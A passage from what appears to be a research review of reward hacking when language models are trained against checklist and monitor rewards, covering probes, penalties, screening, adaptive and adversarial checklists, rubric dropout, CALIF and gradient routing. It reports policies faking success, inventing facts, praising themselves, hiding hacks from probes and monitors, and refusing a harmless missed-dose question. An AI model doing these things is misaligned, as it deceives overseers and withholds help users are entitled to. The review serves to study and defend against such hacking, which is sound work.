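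The researchers also compared two ways to use a monitor. A *penalty* lowers the reward of a flagged response, while *screening* leaves the response out of training. They tried both with language-model judges and with *probes*, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations instead of its text. Under penalties, the policy first exploited weaknesses the probe already had. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal activations also changed so that the probe no longer recognised the same kind of response. Screening prevented this change, but policies still exploited the probe's original weaknesses. With language-model judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

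Stronger penalties reduced hacking but also increased the incentive to fool the monitor. In the most extreme setup, which doubled a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a policy whose answers were almost all wrong. When penalties were weak or rare, the policy kept hacking despite the occasional loss.

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to medical chat and to a third task, writing short biographies, where the policy can raise its score by inventing facts. They made the monitors flag more responses and used easier prompts, a more capable judge, and screening instead of penalties for the probes. The table shows how far hacking fell compared with training without a monitor:

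| Task | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Language-model judge | some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies | Language-model judge | no reduction | 86.2 points |

The improved judge stopped the policy from inventing facts. In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole. The biography probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the hacks the policy produced, compared with 68% of those in its training data.

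*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reported more encouraging results from earlier experiments on similar coding and medical tasks. The best interventions matched the performance of training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat, although their improved judge in medical chat came very close.

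### Fixed checks that held

Some fixed checks survived further training. In the coding experiments, the closest counterpart to a checklist item built from an observed exploit is a probe that Wong and colleagues trained on hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, no policy learned to hack. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new random seeds. But in those seven runs, the policy's activations shifted away from what the probe detected, about as much as they had with the ordinary probes that failed. The probe worked for 400 steps, but it was already losing accuracy.

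Khalifa and colleagues found that a flat penalty for detected cheating kept cheating below 20% in their number-puzzle environment, while true performance continued to improve. They knew whether the policy had really cheated, so their penalty could catch new kinds of cheating, which a list of observed exploits cannot.

Pham and colleagues' own remedy for copying is a more relevant success. Copied sentences and empty sentences earn no reward, and each sentence is compared with all the others written for the same question, so copied text no longer gains reward from being in a good answer. The researchers based both rules on shortcuts they had observed and kept the rules fixed during training. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models did not copy more, refuse more, or write shorter or emptier answers by more than a set margin. At the median, the error rate of the sentences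 they wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

Those measures mostly cover the shortcuts the method was designed to stop. Two language-model judges that compared whole answers rated the trained models about equal to the originals, so training probably caused no large hidden loss in quality, but it brought no overall gain either. The result suggests that a fixed rule can keep working when it removes the credit for a shortcut and leaves the policy no easier alternative. With a separate penalty for copying, empty sentences still earned credit, and the policy turned to writing those instead.

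He et al. at Meta and the developers of Gaia2 both report that their added checks worked, but neither group gives counts over the course of training, so it is unclear how long a check keeps working or whether another exploit replaces the old one. Most of the quantitative evidence on fixed checks therefore comes from coding, mathematics, medicine and retrieval rather than instruction following.

How much a success means depends heavily on run length. In earlier experiments, policies discovered the random-character exploit after about 450 steps, self-praise after 460 to 478, and convincing false refusals after 700 to 1,000. A check that still works at step 300 could later fail in any of these ways.

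Comparing runs by number of steps can also be misleading, because some developers use far more responses per step than others. Lyu and colleagues' policies generated 76,800 responses in 300 steps. Xiaomi's models generate about 25,000 per step, so they reach that total in just over three steps. Xiaomi updates the policy less often per response, but its models have many more chances per step to produce something rare that the judge wrongly accepts.

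More training does not always lead to hacking, however. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in hacking and performance. As a policy gets better at a task, its honest work gets a higher reward, and an exploit that would have raised its reward at the start may no longer do so. A fixed checklist is more likely to last on tasks that the policy can learn to do well than on tasks where it stays stuck.

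### Why some checks should stay out of the reward

Once a check affects the reward, it becomes a poor measure of how much hacking remains. Let $h$ be the share of responses that use an exploit, $r$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the share of honest responses that it wrongly flags. The share of all responses flagged is

$$hr + (1-h)f$$

Training lowers this number both when the policy stops using the exploit, which lowers $h$, and when it learns to hide the exploit, which lowers $r$, so the developer can't tell from the number alone which has happened.

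One of the penalties in *hacktrace*, which used a classifier based on word frequencies, shows how large the difference can be. At first, the classifier scored a randomly chosen cheating solution higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing, because the policy had mostly stopped writing the comments that revealed its cheating. Of the solutions that passed the visible tests during training, 46% were cheating, but the classifier gave only 5 of 344 cheating solutions a score above one half. A developer relying on its flags would have estimated a cheating rate below 1%. A second classifier that was not used in the reward flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

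A check outside the reward is useful only if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the one inside it. Wong and colleagues tested three other language models as judges on responses from three runs in which the policy had trained against Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the other models' accuracy dropped by 30% to 34% even though they had never been part of training. Changing the judge while keeping the same prompt and the same kind of evidence is therefore not enough. A better held-out check uses different evidence, such as hidden tests for coding, or trip wires and human readers for instruction following. In *OPD Before RL*, regrading saved responses with instructions to ignore claims of success revealed a problem that hadn't shown up in the training reward.

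The held-out check also has to include the policy's current responses. Suppose a developer tests a new criterion on 1,000 old responses, 50 of which contain self-praise, and it catches all 50. If the policy later learns to cite invented experts, a judge that believes the citations and a judge that rejects them will get identical scores on the old responses, because none contain such citations. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this result for efforts to remove a single bias. No score on a fixed set of responses can show whether the bias was removed or replaced by another, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The evaluator can tell by measuring true quality and several other features on the trained policy's own responses. None of the 30 published methods reviewed in the paper reported the evidence needed to tell the difference.

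Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of responses throughout Xiaomi's training run. This would be stronger evidence for careful screening if the measurement were independent of the training reward. However, the company's grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, and the 2% figure appears to rely on the same confirmations. If so, the figure could be low because the policy hacked less, because its hacks became harder to detect, or both.

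Held-out checks also become less useful once developers act on the results. A developer who discovers an exploit with one will want to add a criterion against it, and the policy will then be trained to satisfy that criterion. The developer needs a new check for the same exploit, preferably one that relies on different evidence.

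## Updating the checklist during training

Instead of revising the checklist by hand between runs, several research groups have a language model revise it while the policy trains.

Successive checklist updates should reduce total exploitation rather than replace one exploit with another. Counts of known exploits cannot distinguish these outcomes, so false credit and the proxy–gold gap are better measures. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks both by regrading the policy's current responses every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family.

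If updating works, both should fall further than in a run with a fixed checklist. None of the main studies of updating reports that comparison for instruction following, so the evidence is indirect.

### How AMARIS revises a checklist

Peilin Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe the most detailed design. Their system keeps either one checklist for all prompts or a separate one for each prompt, and revises it in four steps:

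1. **Diagnosis.** A language model reads each response along with the checklist and, where there is one, a reference answer. It reports any signs of hacking, quotes the evidence, and suggests which criteria may have encouraged them.
2. **Summary.** A second model combines these reports into a summary of the training step, including the main hacking risk and the weakest criterion.
3. **Memory.** A database stores every diagnosis, summary and edit. The system retrieves the last four summaries and runs about ten searches for similar failures and earlier attempts to fix them.
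4. **Update.** The second model then corrects a failure, raises the standard or leaves the checklist alone. It can add, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete criteria, and it records its reasons in the memory.

One of the paper's examples shows how the system raises the standard. A user asks for exactly three bullet points, each under eight words, on why public-key cryptography matters. The policy had learned to follow the format, but all three of its points were that cryptography keeps things safe. The update cut the weight of the format criterion from 1.00 to 0.25 and added two criteria for specific, informative points. A later response covered key exchange, website authentication and digital signatures.

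The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for up to 400 steps. Its score on IFBench rose from 28.2 to 37.2 with a separate checklist for each prompt, and to 36.4 with a shared one. The best competing method, Rubric-ARM, reached 35.0. Programs check the constraints in IFBench, so the gain can't come from fooling a language-model judge. But IFBench doesn't measure hacking, because a policy can meet more constraints while padding its answers or praising itself.

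### Initial, final and continually updated checklists

Peilin Wu and colleagues also tested whether the checklist has to keep changing. They took the final checklist from a completed AMARIS run and used it, unchanged, from the start of a new run. The table compares the IFBench scores:

| Checklist | Shared by all prompts | One per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, never changed | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Updated without memory | 35.3 | 35.8 |
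| Final, used from the start | 36.1 | 37.1 |
| Updated with memory | 36.3 | 37.1 |

Even the initial checklist did slightly better than the best competing method, so most of the gain over the untrained model comes from ordinary checklist training. Updating the checklist added 1.1 to 1.5 points, and using the final checklist alone gave nearly all of that gain. The remaining difference is at most 0.2 points on IFBench, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.6 across repeated evaluations of a single trained model.

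Results are similar on the other benchmarks, which include science, medicine and creative writing. Across seven benchmarks and both kinds of checklist, continual updating beat the final checklist in 11 of 14 comparisons, by at most 0.4 points, and tied in the other three. This consistency may reflect a small benefit, but several of the scores come from the same trained models, so they are not independent.

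The researchers conclude that a policy benefits from different criteria at different stages of training. But updating may mainly be a way to find a better checklist, which then works even if it stays fixed. This simpler explanation fits the numbers about as well. A developer could go through the updating process once and reuse the final checklist, or try to repair the checklist before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. The researchers did not measure false credit in any of these runs, so it is unclear which approach best prevents hacking. They also caution that a final checklist may not suit a different model, which may have different weaknesses.

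Memory accounts for most of the benefit of updating. In a separate comparison with a shared checklist, the system scored 35.2 on IFBench without memory, 35.9 with only the recent summaries, 36.0 with only the searches, and 36.4 with both. GPT-5.4 also rated the checklists for resistance to exploits, giving the initial ones 5.8 out of 10, those updated without memory 7.3, and those updated with memory 8.1. These ratings are based only on the checklists' text, because nobody trained a policy to attack them.

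### Exploits that AMARIS corrected

In one medical case, a user who had missed a dose of the antibiotic amoxicillin asked whether to double the next one. The policy refused to advise on dosing and told the user to contact a doctor or pharmacist. The refusal was safe but unhelpful, because the standard advice is simple and carries little risk.

Under the checklist, a refusal could outscore a helpful answer. A refusal could score 3.25: 1.00 for avoiding harmful advice, 1.00 for not changing a dose, 0.75 for recommending a professional and 0.50 for cautious language. It missed only the 0.75 for practical next steps. A helpful answer would have scored 3.00 if the judge had counted its advice as a change of dose.

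The memory recorded that an earlier penalty for refusals in general had made the policy too direct about dangerous dosing questions, so the new update was narrower. It stated that common low-risk guidance is allowed, and it cut the reward for recommending a professional to 0.40 and the reward for cautious language to 0.25. It also added a reward of 0.90 for standard guidance with warning signs and a penalty of 0.75 for refusing a harmless request without offering next steps. If the judge applies these criteria as intended, the same refusal earns 1.90 and a full answer earns 4.30. The response printed after the update explains what to do about the missed dose and says not to double the next one.

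In one chemistry case, the policy gave the same correct equation under three headings. Three criteria each rewarded one aspect of the final answer: having one, completing it and labelling it. Earlier small edits to these criteria had not stopped the repetition. The update merged them into one criterion that requires exactly one final answer, keeping the total weight at 3.5. The later response gave the answer once.

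Each case includes only one response from before the update and one from after, so it's unclear how often the corrections worked. The researchers also sorted 1,200 updates by their main purpose. These came from three runs, in science, medicine and instruction following. Updates that mainly corrected failures fell from 126 of 240 in the first 80 steps to 21 of 240 in the last 80. Excessive length was the main problem in 31 of the early updates and 4 of the late ones. Keyword stuffing was more persistent, with counts of 12, 6, 4, 6 and 5 over the five stages of training.

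These counts are consistent with declining exploitation, but they rely on the system's own diagnoses. GPT-OSS-120B both scores and diagnoses the responses, so a policy that fools it would also appear to hack less. There are no matching counts for a run with a fixed checklist, where the same failures might also have declined.

### Comparing responses with a reference answer

*CARE* provides the best evidence that updating the checklist helps instruction following over a longer run. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the checklist in view, and two other models must approve it. During training, the updater compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the reference. If the updater finds that the response gamed a criterion, it rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, which acts as a veto. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference in quality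 into a stricter criterion.

In one example, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast. The checklist required only that the response be a script, and the policy wrote a Python program. The updater then added a requirement for a broadcast script, not a programming script.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its responses with the references. The table shows how the policy's win rate changed:

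| Checklist | Win rate during training |
|---|---|
| Fixed | peaked near step 100, then fell |
| Fixed, with two general items against hacking | began falling after about step 220 |
| Updated with repairs only | fairly stable, but low |
| Updated with stricter criteria only | peaked near step 200, then fell |
| Updated with both | still rising at step 300 |

The two general items are much like the ones developers add by hand, and they seem to have delayed the decline rather than prevented it. With both kinds of update, the win rate averaged 24%, 35% and 45% at steps 100, 200 and 300 over three repeat runs. The policy trained with only repairs finished 23 points behind the full method. Repairs therefore seem to have kept the policy from getting worse, but it also needed stricter criteria to keep improving.

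The win rate measures quality, so hacking may not explain all of the declines. The paper does not report how often hacking occurred over time, and the researchers ran only the full method with several seeds. On final benchmarks, repairs had no consistent advantage over the two fixed items. On InfoBench, which breaks instructions into yes-or-no questions, repairs scored 82.9 and the fixed items 82.0. On FollowBench, which also tests instruction following, repairs scored 64.4 and the fixed items 64.9.

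The run also covers few updates to each checklist. A revised criterion takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. By step 300, the policy had trained on only two or three revised versions of most checklists.

### Searching for the criterion a response fails

AMARIS and *CARE* mainly react to what the policy writes in ordinary training. Two other methods deliberately look for weaknesses.

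In *SibylSense*, Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026) leave the model that writes the checklists unchanged and tune a memory of useful criteria that it reads. They score each criterion $r$ by how well it separates an expert's answer $o^*$ from $J$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_J$ by a language model:

$$\Delta(r) = v(o^*, r) - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v(o_j, r)$$

Here $v$ is a judge's estimate of how fully an answer meets the criterion. Criteria with high scores stay in the memory and guide the writing of new checklists. Eight expert answers are enough to tune it.

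In the next, adversarial step, the researchers train a policy on the resulting checklists until it satisfies most of them, then use its answers as the new comparison set. The old criteria no longer separate these answers from the expert's, so the system has to find new ones. In one medical case, the memory had no criterion for explaining why a stroke treatment was better than the alternatives. A more detailed but less focused answer from the trained policy revealed the omission, and the system added the criterion.

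The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with checklists from each source. The model o4-mini compared its answers with those of the untrained model, using the expert answer as a guide. The table shows how often the trained model won:

| Source of the checklists | Medical questions | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | – |
| Written from a few examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
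| Tuned memory | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Tuned memory, with adversarial answers | 60.6% | 52.9% |

The adversarial step helped in medicine, but the 0.3-point gain on summaries could easily be noise. The scoring rule also rewards any criterion that distinguishes the experts' answers, even if it has little to do with quality. Some of the highest-scoring medical criteria required a single paragraph or no special formatting. A policy could satisfy these by copying the experts' style, so the search for missing criteria can also create new shortcuts.

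Mian Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train the model that does the searching. Their starting point is that a response meets every criterion exactly when it passes the one it is most likely to fail. A *critic*, itself a language model, reads each response and names one probable failure, such as a false claim in a biography. An external validator checks whether the failure is real. The critic is rewarded if it is, and the policy if it is not. With $R = 1$ when response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $c$, and $R = 0$ otherwise, the two models play the game

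$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right]$$

For biographies, the validator compares claims with Wikipedia. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every fact gave 0.867 and took 5.7 times as many checks.

The researchers also trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with a critic that stayed fixed, and with a validator that gave random verdicts:

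| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The policy trained with the fixed critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. With the trained critic, the policy stated more correct facts than it had before training.

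In coding, the critic proposes a test that the program may fail. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with the fixed critic but stayed above 39% with the trained critic. The researchers' explanation is that the policy had learned to evade the fixed critic. The share would also fall if the programs had fewer bugs, but the policy with the fixed critic did no better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, solving 92.1% of the problems compared with 93.3% with the trained critic. That difference is only two problems out of 164, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' explanation.

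Of these studies, *RLAC* comes closest to showing that an updated check stays effective as the policy changes. But its method depends on a validator that can establish the facts, and no such validator exists for whether a response has a friendly tone.

### The costs of a changing checklist

When the checklist changes, rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable. *CARE* reports that the training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, and attributes the dips partly to stricter criteria taking effect. GRPO can still work because it compares responses within a group, and the same checklist scores every response in that group. But the reward curve becomes even less useful for judging progress, so developers need a separate evaluation that stays the same throughout training.

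Later edits can also undo earlier ones. Peilin Wu and colleagues counted how often an update reversed an earlier change within eight steps. Memory reduced the number of reversals from 118 to 75 over three runs, and from 35 to 22 in instruction following.

Removing old prohibitions is another risk. In AMARIS, the average number of criteria against hacking rose from 2.75 early in training to 3.80 in the middle, then fell to 2.05 at the end. If an exploit disappeared because a criterion forbade it, deleting the criterion could let it return. RuHarness, described in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), makes such criteria dormant and reactivates them if the failure recurs. It updates an agent's tools and instructions rather than the model itself, but the same rule could work for a training checklist.

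An updater can also drift away from what users want. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the checklist writer alongside the policy and rewards the writer partly for criteria that produce widely varying scores. An irrelevant criterion that half the responses meet would do very well on that measure alone, so *EvoRubrics* also rewards similarity to a checklist prepared in advance. *MetaRubric* likewise keeps the original requirements when it revises criteria in response to the policy's errors. Both safeguards depend on the original checklist being sound.

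The amount of extra computation depends on the design. AMARIS processes about 2.7 million tokens per training step, or more than a billion over 400 steps. Waiting for each update nearly doubled the training time, to about 146 hours, while running updates in the background added about 5%. *CARE* took 41% more time per step than training with a fixed checklist. Less frequent updates may be enough. AMARIS scored 36.3 on IFBench when it updated every eight steps and 36.4 when it updated every step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates its checklist writer only when rewards stay saturated, meaning the checklist no longer separates good responses from bad ones.

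The most serious problem is that the updater is itself a language model and may miss what the judge misses. In *CARE*, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does both jobs, and the same model accepted most of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the updater's decisions about hacking when it could see a reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it could not.

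Poor decisions also damaged training. With repairs made without references, the policy scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 it reached with a fixed checklist. A mistaken prohibition is especially harmful here because it acts as a veto. The audit appears to cover only cases in which the updater reported hacking, so how often the updater misses new exploits is unknown.

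## Defences that do not rely on a list of known exploits

A checklist item built from an observed exploit can only forbid behaviour that a developer, or a language model that updates the checklist, has already noticed. Four methods from August to October 2026 depend less on knowing the exploits in advance. One makes the criteria less predictable, and another attacks the checklist before the policy can. A third rewards a sign of quality that the original reward leaves out. The fourth lets the policy learn to cheat, but confines that learning to a part of the model that developers later delete.

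### Dropping criteria at random

A policy has many chances to learn a shortcut that the same criterion rewards at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore leaves a random share of each checklist's criteria out of the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt get the same shortened checklist, because GRPO could not fairly compare responses graded on different criteria.

Suppose a checklist has six equally weighted criteria and each step drops three of them. Three ordinary responses each meet criteria 1 to 3 and fail the rest. The table shows how a fourth response does if it passes more:

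| Fourth response | Also passes | Advantage, full checklist | Average advantage, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template that wrongly gets credit for good organisation | 4 | +1.73 | +0.87 |
| Better answer | 4, 5 and 6 | +1.73 | +1.65 |
| False claim of success that the judge believes | 4, 5 and 6 | +1.73 | +1.65 |

Dropout removes criterion 4 half the time. When it does, all four responses tie and the template gains nothing. The better answer loses its lead only when criteria 4, 5 and 6 are all missing, which happens in one in 20 possible selections. But the false claim does exactly as well as the better answer, because it doesn't depend on any particular criterion. Dropout would therefore do little against the kind of self-praise that He and colleagues saw at Meta.

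Real groups vary more, so dropping one criterion rarely produces a tie. The main effect is then noise. Let $u_i$ be the amount by which response $i$ beats its group's average in weighted points, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion is missing with probability $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

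where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the difference between the response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. A lead that comes from one criterion of weight 3 has three times the variance of an equal lead from three criteria of weight 1. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow exploits of a single criterion more than broad improvement. The researchers present this only as an intuition.

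They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, whose checklists average nearly 30 criteria. GPT-4o mini was the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, was the gold judge on two separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives that model's averages over steps 400 to 600:

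| Criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical proxy–gold gap | Science gold score | Science proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, without dropout, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. With half the criteria missing, it fell 16.4 points. At step 600, the gold judge rejected 39% of the training judge's credits with dropout and 48% without it. In medicine, it rejected 44% with dropout and 47% without.

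The researchers recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In medicine, they tested five rates from 20% to 60% on the largest model, and the gold score changed by +0.6, +1.0, +0.4, +2.0 and −0.5 points, from the lowest rate to the highest. At 60%, the remaining criteria may no longer cover enough of what makes an answer good. The medical gains could be noise, because nearly every result comes from a single run. Only one configuration was repeated. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science results are more convincing, since both dropout rates raised the gold score at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

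Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical checklist has three criteria about the age after which a child's elbow injury becomes rare. If each is dropped independently half the time, all three are missing together only one time in eight, so a shortcut that satisfies them usually still earns reward. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8 comes from the repeated configuration and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

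Dropout needs only a small change to the reward code and no extra judge calls. However, it would also remove exploit-derived items from the reward on some steps, and the exploits they forbid could then earn reward again. A developer who wants to use both dropout and exploit-derived items should probably exempt those items from dropout. The researchers suggest this as a possible extension but did not test it.

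### Attacking the checklist before training

Dropout does not change the criteria, and a language model may have written bad ones. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 169 tasks that no honest response can complete as asked. In one, the user wants a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The supplied evidence includes no trials of prevention, so an honest response has to say that the evidence supports no such number. One criterion in a checklist written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a zero chance. A dishonest answer that followed this criterion scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

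Eleven models wrote checklists for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer to beat each checklist, and a smaller Claude model graded it against a prepared honest answer. The researchers counted a checklist as exploited if Opus 5's answer scored at least as well as the honest one while making claims that the evidence didn't support. This happened on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model had written the checklist. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the rates were 36% to 98%. Checklists based on the researchers' notes about which claims the evidence supported were never exploited on those 45 tasks, though the same notes determined which answers counted as dishonest.

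More specific criteria did not always help. A generic checklist that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers was exploited on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a detailed criterion exactly which false claim to make. Asking the checklist writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three models, from 36% to 22%, 42% to 36%, and 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically clear, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons.

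The failures can be repaired in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method called RubricArmor that repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion but fail the task.
2. A judge checks whether it really passes, and a second judge, which can't see the checklist, checks whether the claimed flaw is real and serious.
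3. A repair model rewrites the checklist to catch the flaw.
4. The new checklist replaces the old one only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the change.

For example, a checklist for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris. The attacker writes that Paris is the capital and is in Asia, and the repair adds a check for the wrong continent. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change. On one benchmark the average checklist grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most repairs seem to have reworded criteria instead of adding new ones.

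The researchers measured how often each method's checklists gave the better of two responses a higher score. Across nine sets of questions, the average was 70.1% for checklists written directly from the prompt, 74.0% for the best existing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad response.

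Yang and colleagues also trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 real user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing the checklist. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test that corrects for response length, the 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 28.9% before training to 30.2% after training with directly written checklists, and to 33.6% with RubricArmor. GPT-4.1 judged these benchmarks and may share weaknesses with GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers did not measure false credit during training and describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

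RubricArmor also depends on a model that can recognise a bad response, and the choice of model can matter a lot. *ImpossibleRubrics* tested this on 45 attacks on checklists written by Claude Opus 5, changing only the model that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The share of exploited checklists was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If RubricArmor's quality judge varies this much, the choice of model would affect which flaws are reported and repaired. RubricArmor also uses a single model for every role except the judge that applies the checklist, so the attacker and the quality judge may miss the same flaws.

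A flaw that an attacker can exploit may never matter in training. Qin and colleagues removed the attacker from 18 of the hard tasks and had Claude Sonnet write five ordinary answers to each without seeing the checklist. On 13 tasks at least one answer was honest, and the highest-scoring answer was honest on all 13. On the other five tasks every answer was dishonest, so no checklist could have selected an honest one. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure, in which a weakness earns no reward until the policy writes a response that uses it. But choosing among five answers is a much weaker search than hundreds of training steps, so these flaws could still matter in training.

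### Rewarding an answer to the request itself

An attacker may overlook a missing criterion, but some omissions are predictable. Rewards based on constraints often don't check whether the response answers the request. In the training runs by Yoon and colleagues, programs checked the constraints. One user asked for a piece of code to be explained without using any word more than five times, and the trained policy answered only "config". Another user asked for definitions of four musical forms, with a special marker in place of bullet points. The policy gave the marker and the four names but no definitions. The programs gave both answers full marks, while a language-model judge gave each 1 out of 10 for quality.

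Training made such answers more common, especially for constraints on individual words, which were hardest for the models. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Across all five set-ups, responses that newly passed the checks scored 2.05 points lower on quality than the original model's answers to the same prompts.

The researchers' remedy, CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and response $y$,

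$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, which the programs check. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the reward does not include. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request to explain some code, so the second factor would count against it.

Rewarding that probability directly created a new exploit. The policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its average response grew to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards a range instead of the highest possible value. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that the original policy gives to a response when it sees only the request. Before training, the original policy answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The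 $\ell$ values of these two answers set a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that the response satisfies, the reward is normally

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A near-empty answer that satisfies its only constraint gets a reward of 1, while a full answer that breaks the constraint gets nothing. CALIF therefore works mainly by comparing responses that all satisfy the constraints. In a group where every response satisfies them and none is above the upper limit, the bonus alone determines the advantages, however small the bonus is. This may be why quality stayed near its original level for every bonus size the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.

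The table averages results over the five set-ups. The last column gives the share of single-turn AdvancedIF prompts on which a response met every criterion. These criteria cover far more than the programs check.

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 | 28.3 |
| Programs only | 44.9 | 2.96 | 27.6 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 | 31.8 |

CALIF loses more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, but much of that gain came from responses that users would not want. It still scored higher than the untrained model on AdvancedIF in all five set-ups. A stronger KL penalty could also protect quality, but it almost eliminated the gain. At the setting that kept the smallest model's quality at 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with 28.8 for CALIF at a quality of 4.01.

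The researchers also replaced the likelihood bonus with a bonus from a language-model judge. Training with the judge's bonus led to higher scores for quality than CALIF in three of four comparisons, perhaps because training and evaluation used the same judging instructions. CALIF satisfied more constraints in all four and did not need a second model.

Nobody has tested CALIF with a judge that grades open-ended criteria, though the same bonus could be added to a checklist score. The bonus would probably help most against answers that leave out the substance. A full answer followed by one sentence of self-praise has nearly the same average likelihood as the answer alone, so CALIF would barely distinguish the two. The method also depends on the original policy already answering requests well. If it doesn't, a much better answer could fall outside the range.

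### Letting the policy cheat, then removing what it learned

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which allows the policy to learn an exploit, whereas the other approaches try to prevent this. GRAFT freezes the model's original weights and adds two sets of new parameters, called "forget" and "retain". When a monitor flags a response as a hack, the update changes only the forget set. Other responses update both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

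The monitor never changes the reward, so the policy earns no extra reward by hiding a hack from it. Wong and colleagues' experiments showed that penalising detected hacks does create an incentive to hide them. GRAFT also trains the retain set on its own, usually on separate tasks with no opportunity to cheat, so that the model still works after the deletion.

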